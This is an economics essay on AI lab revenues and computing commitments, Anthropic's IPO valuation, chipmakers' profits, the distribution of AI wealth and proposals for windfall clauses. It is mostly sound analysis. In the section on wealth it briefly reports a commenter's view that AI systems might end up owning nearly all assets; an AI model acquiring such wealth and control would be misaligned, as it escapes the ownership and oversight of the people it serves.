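Anthropic's second-quarter results were what optimists hoped to see. It spent $2.3 billion more on computing than in the first quarter and took in $6.9 billion more, about $3 for each extra dollar. In the third quarter, each extra dollar brought in only about $1.26, leaving little for staff and other costs. That could mean competitors were catching up, or that Anthropic had paid for computing before it had the customers to use it, and one quarter isn't enough to tell which. The ratio also combines the cost of training new models with the cost of answering customers, and only the second rises with every sale.

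Anthropic has committed to buying far more computing. Its purchase commitments and leases come to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Some payments run to 2045. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports another $150–175 billion in deals without fixed dollar amounts.

The company can cancel some of these contracts, including a deal with SpaceX that it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice. But Tully found that 70% of the big infrastructure contracts in the October prospectus, by value, were non-cancellable. Customers have made no similar commitment, since 79% of revenue comes from usage-based sales and many buyers can cut their spending whenever they like. Five customers supply about a quarter of the revenue.

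Anthropic's computing commitments give a rough idea of how much business it is counting on. After the first year, they average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If computing still took 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, that spending would imply revenue of about $200 billion a year. Anthropic would then be one of the largest companies in the world, with sales equal to 0.17% of world output. It will probably sign more contracts if demand grows, so $200 billion is closer to the least it hopes for than to a forecast.

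### OpenAI and the best model

OpenAI isn't listed and publishes no accounts, so its figures come from leaks and interviews. Its revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter, against Anthropic's $17 billion, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. It also reports that OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic and has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, a price it negotiated with a few investors.

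Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues aren't quite comparable. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the difference could be large.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that the two labs together take 86% of what businesses spend on language models through APIs, the software connections that customers build on. That fits the earlier suggestion that businesses are slower than the developers on OpenRouter to try cheap models. But each lab's sales may still rise and fall with each release. People familiar with OpenAI blamed its flat autumn largely on GPT-6.2, which got a mixed reception after GPT-6 had sold well. Mowshowitz likewise attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter to a period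 when its models compared less well with others. If so, neither lab has yet tied its customers down in the way that the essay *Up the Stack* predicts.

Anthropic's customers spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as a year before, excluding fixed-price consumer plans. They are enthusiastic, but they may still leave for something better. Anthropic also estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from accounts that broke its rules, and Mint thinks these probably include rival labs training on Claude's answers.

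### Which layer earns the most

Chipmakers are earning very large profits. The table gives their operating profit for the latest quarter, which ended in September for most and on 25 October for Nvidia.

| | Revenue | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | $145 billion | $80.0 billion | 55% |
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| SK hynix | $79 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% |
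| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |

The figures come from NVIDIA, Mint's *AI chip shortage could worsen in 2027*, and Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026), with won converted at the exchange rates those reports imply. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, made a net profit of $23.6 billion on sales of $46.7 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

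Samsung, Nvidia and SK hynix together made $220 billion in profit in three months, about eight times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. At that pace they would earn $880 billion a year, or 0.7% of world output. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's claim that chip suppliers control the real bottleneck looks right for 2026, although they were referring to TSMC and Nvidia, and two of the three companies earning the most make memory. Some of the profit comes from outside AI, because Samsung and SK hynix also sell memory for phones and computers. But SK hynix (2026) attributes the higher prices to demand for AI memory, and Samsung's chip division earned about 15 times as much as a year earlier.

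An 80% margin in a business with several competitors is mostly economic rent from a shortage. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 because new factories are difficult and slow to build. Anthropic is one of the companies paying more because of it. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* reports that the company took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter because demand had forced it to buy computing hardware at a premium.

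The suppliers can earn more than the labs take in because the labs and cloud companies are spending more on AI than they earn from it, using money from investors, lenders and their other businesses. Some of that money comes from the suppliers. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Micron, TSMC, Broadcom, AMD, Google and Microsoft bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing. If Nvidia invests $1 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's sales rise by $1 billion without any increase in sales of AI to users. Chip profits are therefore a better guide to who is receiving investors' money now than to who will earn the most once users' payments have to cover the full cost of AI.

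### Tripling for six years

The strongest numbers on the optimists' side are about growth. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, published by Epoch AI, added up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. It was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. They put the whole generative AI market at close to $200 billion a year, and worked out what would happen if it tripled every year. It would reach $600 billion after one year, then $1.8 trillion, $5.4 trillion, $16 trillion and $49 trillion. After six years it would be $146 trillion, which is more than the world produces now. As a formula, the time needed is

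t = ln(118/0.2) / ln 3 = 5.8 years

where 118 and 0.2 are world output and AI revenue in trillions of dollars. World output would grow in the meantime, but at this speed that makes only a few months' difference.

You and Bye call the calculation very naive and say it isn't a reasonable forecast, mainly because growth slows as companies get bigger. The easy technical gains run out, and most of the likely customers have already signed up. They describe a typical slowdown from tripling to doubling, then to growth of 50% a year and then to 20–30%. If AI revenue triples once, doubles once, grows by half once and then grows 25% a year, it reaches $3.5 trillion after six years instead of $146 trillion. That would be about 3% of today's world output, and still far more than any industry of this age has ever earned.

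The naive version also requires AI companies to add $97 trillion of sales in its sixth and final year, which customers couldn't spend unless world output were growing explosively too. And revenue is not a share of output, as the first section showed.

The calculation shows that growth has to slow down within a few years unless AI remakes the economy. You and Bye think each further year of tripling would be evidence that it will. They leave open whether the recent burst came from a single threshold, crossed in late 2025 when coding agents became good enough to rely on, or whether there are more thresholds ahead.

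Growth has since dropped below their benchmark. By the end of October, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion and OpenAI's was about $50 billion. The combined total was 25% above the August figure, a pace of roughly 2.4-fold a year, and OpenAI's revenue was then flat in November. Three months is a short time, and Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again. But at 2.4-fold a year the same calculation gives more than seven years, and Anthropic told investors to expect its growth rate to fall.

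### What Anthropic's shares are worth

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock market listing on record. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each for $81.3 billion, and a private sale brought the total to $107.3 billion. If the banks used their option to buy more shares, the listing would total about $93.5 billion excluding the private sale, the figure investors' columns were quoting by December.

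News reports that day valued the company at $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion, depending on which share price and share count they used. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Some reports counted only shares outstanding, which are the ones that exist now. Others used the fully diluted count, which adds shares that employees and others have a right to receive, for example through stock options, and is more than a third larger. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives both values for the first close. In the table, the first three values based on shares outstanding are calculated from that report's share count.

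| | Share price | On shares outstanding | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook's estimate of fair value | $79.00 | $1.03 trillion | $1.42 trillion |
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.08 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.46 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| Close on 4 December | $126.00 | $1.66 trillion | $2.26 trillion |

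So a reader who saw "$1.75 trillion" in November and "$1.66 trillion" in December might think the shares had fallen, when they had risen by 30%. The fully diluted value is the better guide to the profits investors expect, because everyone who will own a share will have a claim on those profits. In the first seven days of trading, the share price ranged from $73.85 to $115.10, a difference of about $740 billion in fully diluted value, while the company's accounts stayed the same.

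### What profit would justify $2 trillion?

By the first section's formula for a steady profit, a value of $2 trillion at a required return of 8% needs a profit of $160 billion a year, or 0.14% of world output. Anthropic earns far less than that today. If its profits started only in five years, its value would have to grow to $2 trillion × 1.08⁵, or $2.94 trillion, by then to compensate investors for the wait. That value would need a profit of $235 billion a year, about 0.2% of today's world output. With the same delay and a required return of 12%, the profit would have to be $423 billion a year, or 0.36%.

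A price of $2 trillion implies that investors on average expect Anthropic to earn about $235 billion a year, close to Nvidia's latest quarterly profit multiplied by four ($261 billion). That is a high expectation for a company that is barely breaking even. If Anthropic kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need sales of $940 billion a year. Those sales would be nearly 12 times the October rate and would require growth of 63% a year for five years. Investors could still pay this price without believing that AI will take over the economy.

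Investors might instead be paying for a small chance of enormous profits. If Anthropic earned a tenth of world output as profit, starting in five years, it would be worth about $100 trillion today at an 8% discount rate. A 2% chance of that would justify a $2 trillion valuation even if the company were otherwise worthless. At a 12% discount rate, the chance would have to be nearly 4%. The share price doesn't show which of these beliefs investors hold, but it suggests that few of them think Anthropic is likely to take over the economy.

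The rise in Anthropic's valuation has also weakened an older argument. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* drew on the 2,500-fold gap between Anthropic's $4 billion valuation in 2023 and a $10 trillion one. In December 2026 the gap was about fourfold, so anyone who thought the 2023 valuation was good evidence against AGI should consider the new one much weaker evidence.

### What a share price leaves out

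All this revenue comes from AI that people still supervise, and the whole market is worth about 0.3% of the world's wages. The labs' margins are thin because several companies have similar models and customers can still hire a person instead. A single company with superintelligence would face neither limit, but if three companies had it, competition would limit their margins at least as much as it does now. Anthropic's operating loss of 3% can't be used to tell which outcome is more likely.

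Revenue could become a misleading measure of AI progress. If labs kept their best models for their own use, as some of their employees have discussed, sales might slow even while the technology improved faster. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and he reports that the company warned investors it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. Spending on that work appears as a cost in current accounts, whether or not the work eventually succeeds.

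Share prices are also an incomplete guide to the value of superintelligence, because they reflect only the futures in which shareholders get paid. An investor who expected superintelligence within five years, and a government to seize its profits, would pay no more for Anthropic than one who thought superintelligence impossible. The same is true of an investor who took seriously the prospectus's warning that AI models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

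## Who would own the gains if nothing were changed?

Most people live mainly on wages. If AI cut labour's share of world income, the difference would go to whoever owned the companies, machines and land. Under present law those owners would owe everyone else nothing beyond their taxes. So the people who stand to gain most are roughly those who already own these things.

### Who owns shares today

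The richest tenth of US households own about 87% of all shares and mutual funds. The next 40% owned 11.6% in the first quarter of 2026, down from 21.2% in 2002, and the bottom half owned 1.1%, according to the Federal Reserve (*Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*). The totals include shares in corporations that aren't listed on any stock exchange (note to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*).

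Stocks made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the height of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The richest 1% of households held 31.7% of all wealth in the third quarter of 2025, about as much as the bottom 90% combined, CBS News reports. Their wealth totaled $55 trillion in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. Based on these figures, American households own roughly $57 trillion of stocks. If AI doubled the price of every stock, the richest tenth would gain about $50 trillion and the bottom half about $0.6 trillion. The stock holdings of the richest 0.1% grew by $2 trillion in the year to early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*. That increase is about three times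 the value of all the stocks the bottom half owns.

The poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in housing. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a late-2025 essay, Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is about the worst thing to own when machines take over work, because it isn't used to make computers, robots or energy, and the rich won't want it. They add that little of its price comes from the land, since the price of a median American house ($411,000) would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

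The richest tenth of people worldwide own three quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own 2%, according to the *World Inequality Report 2026*. The richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own over 6%, up from almost 4% in 1995. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) puts their average fortune at $1.2 billion and the average for the poorer half of humanity at $7,550. At a return of 8%, $7,550 brings in about $600 a year, so somebody who lost her wages and had to live on that income would have $1.65 a day.

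### Who owns the labs

Ordinary savers already own part of Google's frontier lab through index funds (funds that buy a slice of the whole market), nearly all of which hold shares in its parent company, Alphabet. The two companies whose main business is selling models have had far fewer owners. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation 26%, and staff and other investors 47%. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had about 11% by the end of that year. OpenAI has raised more money since, which will have reduced the percentage held by anyone who did not buy more.

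Anthropic's owners include its founders and staff, Amazon, Google and the state investment funds of Singapore and Qatar. Buyers in the November 2026 listing paid $81.3 billion for between 5% and 6% of the company's fully diluted shares. Nvidia, Microsoft and the other firms in the private sale got a little under 2%. Owners from before the listing kept more than 90%.

A listing lets anyone with some savings and a brokerage account buy in, but most of Anthropic's growth in value so far came before it listed. The company's value rose about 375-fold between 2023 and the listing, though early investors earned less than that on each share because the company kept issuing new shares. People who got shares at the offer price were up 52% by 4 December.

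In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei could imagine AI companies, chipmakers and firms that build on AI together taking in about $3 trillion a year, with a combined value of about $30 trillion and personal fortunes well into the trillions. At that value, a person would need about 3% of the whole industry to have a trillion dollars. He noted that John D. Rockefeller's wealth, at the same fraction of American GDP, would be about $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk had already passed that. Revenue of $3 trillion is only 2.5% of world output. Investors who wanted 8% a year would pay $30 trillion for a steady annual profit of $2.4 trillion, but that is an implausible 80% of revenue. If they expected profits to grow by 5% a year, they would pay the same for a current profit of $900 billion. Amodei's valuation therefore assumes that the companies would still be growing quickly.

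Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily judge. Large investors can pay experts to examine it, but small investors can't, so they offer less for shares. When Trammell and Patel's essay came out, the sultan of Oman could buy shares of xAI, but Americans could not buy them through a workplace pension account.

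Trammell sounded less worried in June 2026. He told Patel that private companies, excluding tiny firms, still account for well under 20% of the American market, and that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to list before long. AI might also make the paperwork for listing cheaper. He expected the long trend towards easier investing to continue. Anthropic's listing five months later fits that view, though it doesn't help people with no money to invest.

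### Why old fortunes fade

Knowing who was rich a thousand years ago is very little help in predicting who is rich now. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, found this puzzling, because someone who owns 1% of the world's resources and reinvests the proceeds should keep owning 1%. His main explanation was that most income goes to people for working. The ILO estimates that owners of capital receive about 48% of world income, so someone with 1% of the capital receives about 0.48% of the income. (Christiano used 0.3%.) If everyone saves the same fraction of their income, that person supplies only 0.48% of next year's new capital, so their share of all capital falls.

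Governments also tax fortunes, and when owners die, their money passes to heirs or managers who want different things. Christiano thought this drift happened in every generation. Machines that could do all work would remove most of the ways that owners lose wealth or control over it. An owner of 1% of the machines would also collect 1% of the income from work, and might leave the fortune to an AI manager that shared the owner's aims and never died. Christiano thought it plausible, though far from certain, that the distribution of wealth and influence would then stay roughly as it was when such machines arrived.

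Trammell and Patel reach a more extreme conclusion by building on the work of Thomas Piketty, the French economist who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not readily replace labour, at least in the United States. But if robots can use the hammers, extra capital stays useful, and nothing limits the growth of the largest fortunes.

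The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from assets and everyone owned the same mix of them, income would become as unequal as wealth. But the rich own more of the assets that AI would make valuable, so income would be even more unequal than that. An illustrative figure is 0.95. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

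### Two fortunes

Even the 0.95 figure depends on everyone saving the same fraction of income and earning the same return. A fortune grows at its rate of return times the fraction of that return its owner saves. Suppose one family has $100,000, earns 10% on it and spends half the income, so its savings grow 5% a year. Another has $10 million, earns 15% and spends a fifth of the income, so its fortune grows 12% a year.

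| Years | Small fortune | Large fortune | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $10 million | 100 |
| 10 | $163,000 | $31 million | 191 |
| 20 | $265,000 | $96 million | 364 |
| 50 | $1.15 million | $2.9 billion | 2,520 |

If the first family also earns $70,000 a year in wages and saves a tenth of them, its savings grow by $5,000 from investments and $7,000 from wages in the first year. That is 12%, as fast as the large fortune grows. If its wages also rise by 12% a year, the ratio stays at 100. Without the wages, the ratio grows as the table shows.

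The rich already tend to earn higher returns. American universities with the largest endowments earned more on their investments than the others between 1980 and 2010, which Piketty attributes to big funds being able to afford better managers and having more investments to choose from. Good AI advice might narrow that gap. But Trammell and Patel expect some of the fastest-growing companies to stay closed to small investors, and if nearly all the wealth belonged to a few people, companies would have little reason to list their shares for everyone else.

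New fortunes also displace old ones today, because founders and early employees own much of a young company. AI systems that founded companies would be property, so their owners would collect the founder's share. The remaining limit on old fortunes would be heirs who spend the money, and rich families can already restrict that spending with trusts. American foundations must normally spend 5% of their assets a year, which would hardly slow the growth of one that earned 30%. On this argument, the world's wealth would end up with whoever started rich, saved the most and took the right amount of risk.

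The writer L Rudolf L predicts a frozen society even if the rich don't earn higher returns than everyone else. If everybody has equally good AI advisers, all fortunes grow at the same rate, so nobody catches up. He also thinks that capital will buy more than it does now. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and had far more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX won easily because it had better people. Exceptional people are hard to find and often don't care much about pay, but a company could copy an exceptional AI researcher as many times as it could pay for the computing. Talented outsiders would then lose their main way of beating the rich.

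### Objections to the spiral

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but doubts that the share would approach 100%. Albrecht (2026) explains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that people keep adding capital only while the return covers wear and obsolescence and still compensates them for waiting. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, so if savers want a further 4%, a chip has to earn 34% of its price each year. Once there are so many chips that another would earn less, investment only replaces old ones, and capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%. Faster progress makes this levelling off more likely because it makes last year's machines obsolete sooner.

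Albrecht shows that the extreme outcome needs strong assumptions, but inequality could still rise a lot without it. If capital's share of income rose from 48% to 70%, workers would receive 30% instead of 52%. Wages would still help small savers, but less than they do now.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives a simple model in which wages could recover even if machines could satisfy nearly every want. In it, people get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human work. As machine output keeps growing, each doubling eventually cuts the value of another machine-made good by more than half, so spending moves to human work and labour's share of income approaches 100%. This no longer holds if new machine-made goods that people want just as much keep appearing.

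Imas questioned whether the rich would keep saving. He told Patel that great industrialists have usually ended up buying a lot of things and building libraries to win admiration. Patel replied that a few exceptions would be enough, since a person who never stopped accumulating would eventually own most of the economy. Trammell added that such people have always existed, but their heirs wasted the money or their foundations gave it away. Imas admitted he had no answer if a handful of exceptions could decide the outcome.

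In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt L Rudolf L's argument. One, which he rates pretty likely, is that governments would step in. Voters who put up with billionaires because the economy needs entrepreneurs might feel differently about immortal rich people who did no work. L Rudolf L is less hopeful, because large reductions in inequality have historically followed total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. Alexander also considers whether families might divide their fortunes among many children, but concludes that this wouldn't matter much, because some of the rich would keep theirs whole.

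All these writers assume that people would still own the machines. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about AI often depend on unstated and sometimes false assumptions. One commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay thinks human ownership is such an assumption, and expects AI systems to understand new kinds of assets before people do and end up owning nearly all of them.

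### Which countries would gain

The companies earning the most from AI are based in a few places. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are American. TSMC is Taiwanese, and Samsung and SK hynix are South Korean. ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, is Dutch. These countries' governments can tax the companies' profits and many of their shareholders and staff. A Nigerian who buys Anthropic shares can receive part of its profit, but Nigeria can't tax the company's American earnings.

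Poor countries have mostly had labour to sell. Over the past 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones, because modern equipment made their workers much more productive. According to Trammell and Patel, machines that replaced labour would end this kind of growth, and each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Imas worries that rich countries could also automate the production of the basic goods they now import.

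Natural resources would help a few countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, or around $6 trillion a year. Even if all of that went to the poorer half of humanity, it would come to about $1,500 a person a year. Foreigners also own some of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

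Trammell advises poor countries to buy shares in the AI economy soon, through a state fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases. He told Patel that he would put this ahead of retraining workers, though he would do both. Buying $1,000 of shares for each of 200 million people would cost $200 billion, a large sum for a poor country, and at a return of 8% each person would get $80 a year.

The country would also have to pick the right shares. Imas said that if AI spreads as electricity did, every successful company will use it, and an ordinary index fund will share in the gains. If a few companies keep the profits, as happened with social media, a fund without those companies will miss most of the gains. The gap between open and closed models therefore matters to Nigeria as well as to Anthropic's shareholders.

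### Richer and further behind

Inequality can grow while poverty disappears. In the table of two fortunes, the smaller one grows more than elevenfold in 50 years, and the family's yearly income from it rises from $10,000 to $115,000. Even so, the family ends up 25 times further behind the larger fortune than it was at the start.

In Trammell's hopeful case, small savings would come to buy much more. If machines could do most work, investments would earn very high returns, or machine-made goods would get much cheaper every year. He regards these as equivalent. When prices fall by 23% in a year, $100 kept in a drawer buys 30% more by the end of it. An average person in the poorer half of humanity who could invest $7,550 at a real return of 30% a year would have $104,000 after ten years. The average member of the richest 0.001% would go from $1.2 billion to $16.5 billion. The poorer person would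 no longer be poor, though the richer one would still have about 159,000 times as much.

This works only for people who can leave savings for ten years in something that earns the 30%. Much of the wealth held by the world's small savers is in homes or land, and people without savings would gain nothing this way. Falling prices would help them only if they had some income. The price of machine-made goods would fall much further than the price of a famous beach or an hour of a popular doctor's time, which the rich could bid up. Ordinary housing might get cheaper if Trammell and Patel are right about it, which would help tenants and hurt owners.

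Prices might also not fall much. If an AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for $29 when a person charges $30, employers will switch. The bookkeeper then loses $30 and society saves only $1, far too little to compensate her. The researcher Molly Kinder calls a period like this the "messy middle". Trammell thinks it would take an unlikely coincidence for AI to be good enough to replace so many people but only slightly cheaper. He thinks the risk is greater in poor countries, because people there start with less and own few assets that would gain value as the world economy grows.

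Charity could in principle end poverty while leaving wealth unequal. L Rudolf L imagines American billionaires spending 1% of their wealth on people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, before that 1% could give every person on Earth $500,000. This would take 16 years if their wealth doubled every year, or about 144 years if it grew 8% a year.

Very fast growth could also create wealth gaps between people who started out equal. Alexander imagines a state that pays everyone $50,000 a year while investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who saved half of the first payment would have $25 million after a year, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next $50,000. People born after the boom would start with only the payment, however thrifty they were.

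## Can AI companies bind themselves to share a windfall?

Most people own too little to live on the returns from AI, so their share of its profits would depend on what the owners gave up. AI companies could promise to give some up now, while the profits are hypothetical and the promise costs them little. In a windfall clause, a company agrees to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, worked out how such a contract might operate. OpenAI helped fund their research.

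### How much a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues count yearly pre-tax profits of about 1% of world output or more as a windfall. A company that signed their proposed Windfall Clause would owe money to a separate body, which would spend it for the benefit of people everywhere. As with income tax brackets, the company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. The paper gives these rates only as an illustration.

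For a company with profits equal to 5% of world output, the payment as a percentage of world output would be

(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 4) = 0.809

which is about 16% of its profits. With world output at $118 trillion, the company would earn $5.9 trillion and owe $955 billion, or roughly $120 for every person alive.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
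|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $590 billion | $4.7 billion | 0.8% |
| 1% | $1.18 trillion | $10.6 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.36 trillion | $247 billion | 10% |
| 5% | $5.9 trillion | $955 billion | 16% |
| 10% | $11.8 trillion | $2.1 trillion | 18% |
| 20% | $23.6 trillion | $8.0 trillion | 34% |

Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, so the company is always better off earning more. The small payments below 1% make the commitment easier to enforce, because a company that has paid for years would find it hard to convince a court that it never meant to be bound.

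In 2020, *The Windfall Clause* described Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, as the only firm in the world that earned enough to owe anything. Samsung, Nvidia and SK hynix would now owe something too, but only about $5 billion of the $880 billion a year they are earning between them. The amount is so small because the clause applies to each company's profits separately. If ten companies each earned 0.5% of world output, they would owe $47 billion in total, a twentieth of what one company with the same combined profit would owe. The clause would therefore share little of a rich industry's profits unless one company earned most of them.

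### Why signing early matters

Directors of American companies have a duty to act in their company's interests, so shareholders might sue over a promise to give away trillions of dollars. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts rarely second-guess directors but expect corporate gifts to be reasonable. The courts use the federal limit on tax deductions for company donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. The table shows that a windfall clause could exceed that limit.

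O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge a company's promise to share a windfall by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare the promise to stock options, such as those Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at $100 million. He later made $5.3 billion from them before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

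In an example from *The Windfall Clause*, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. It would then owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments are worth $65 billion in 2019, and the 1% chance reduces this to $650 million. That is about one and a half times what the most generous American corporate donor gave in 2015.

The same method gives a very different answer for a leading lab today. Suppose, as in the discussion of Anthropic's share price, that a company is worth $2 trillion entirely because it has a 2% chance of earning a tenth of world output. The clause would take 18% of those profits, so signing it would cost shareholders about $360 billion. Directors would struggle to defend that as a reasonable gift. O'Keefe and colleagues expected this problem and called the project time-sensitive, because a company that can see a windfall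 coming has more to lose by signing.

The report suggests that a company might sign because governments could otherwise tax or seize its profits, and because a public commitment wins over customers and staff. It cites a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. The company would get these benefits immediately but make the payments later, if at all.

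### Ways around the clause

A company might try to move its profits to a subsidiary to avoid sharing them, so the contract would have to count the profits of the whole group. The company could not empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because the law allows dividends only out of what is left after debts, and the money owed under the contract would be a debt. Selling the AI to a company that had not signed the contract would not help either, since the sale price would count as profit.

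It is hard to prevent a company from avoiding a profit-sharing pledge by spending its revenue. A lab that puts all its revenue into training the next model reports no profit and owes nothing, however much of the economy it controls. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on market value instead, which is harder to hold down without angering shareholders. But a company might then owe a large sum in a year when it lost money.

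Investors might also prefer rivals that had not signed. The report's best answer is to give the distributor non-voting shares instead of cash, and to let the company sell new shares whose holders would be paid first from the windfall. The company could then still raise money, but each sale of these shares would weaken its promise.

The paper also acknowledges that a company with a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world and might defeat, manipulate or bribe whoever tried to enforce the contract. It proposes that the company pay the distributor's legal fees and that the distributor get access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court, but admits that such measures couldn't guarantee the rule of law. On the whole, its authors are "not very confident" that anyone should adopt the clause.

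### When rival companies would join

A company may hesitate to sign a windfall clause if its competitors don't. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied this problem with a model of an AI race first developed by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each company has a randomly assigned ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is c − s, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise, a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

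If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. Here e, which the authors call enmity, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with disaster. A windfall clause makes the winner donate a fraction τ of the prize, and the companies value the donated part at 1 − d, where d measures how much they dislike the causes it goes to. The payoffs become

winner: s × [(1 − τ) + τ(1 − d)]

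loser: s × [(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)]

where s is the winner's safety. If the winner donates everything (τ = 1), both payoffs are s(1 − d). Nobody gains by coming first, so nobody has a reason to cut corners.

The main example has two companies with abilities between 0 and 2, and e = 0.5. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 23% and each company's expected payoff is 0.58. With a full pledge there is no disaster and each company gets 1 − d, so both do better if d is below about 0.42. A more dangerous race makes joining more attractive. With five companies, the model's formulas give a 45% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.33 without a clause, so joining is worthwhile if d is below 0.67. The companies would then sign even if they liked the chosen causes less than a rival's victory. The clause takes effect only if every company signs, so no company can stay out while the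 others pay.

Part of the gain comes from safety and part from sharing the prize, since a losing company gets 1 − d instead of 1 − e. If the AI were certain to be safe, two companies that didn't know who would win could each expect 0.75 without a clause, so joining would benefit them only if d were below 0.25. The model also assumes that no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster, that disaster hurts all companies equally, that only one company wins, and that the winner pays what it promised.

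Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely wish to withdraw from the clause once they knew who was ahead, and that the leader would still prefer the clause it signed to none. Their equations don't support this for a leader that is well ahead. In the two-company example, a company with a lead of 0.5 or more can win with full safety and no clause. It would then collect 1, compared with only 1 − d under a full pledge. Leads that large occur in 56% of races. If d is 0.3, the leader would be better off withdrawing from the full pledge in about two thirds of all races. The clause is therefore much less attractive to a company that knows it will win than to companies that don't yet know who will.

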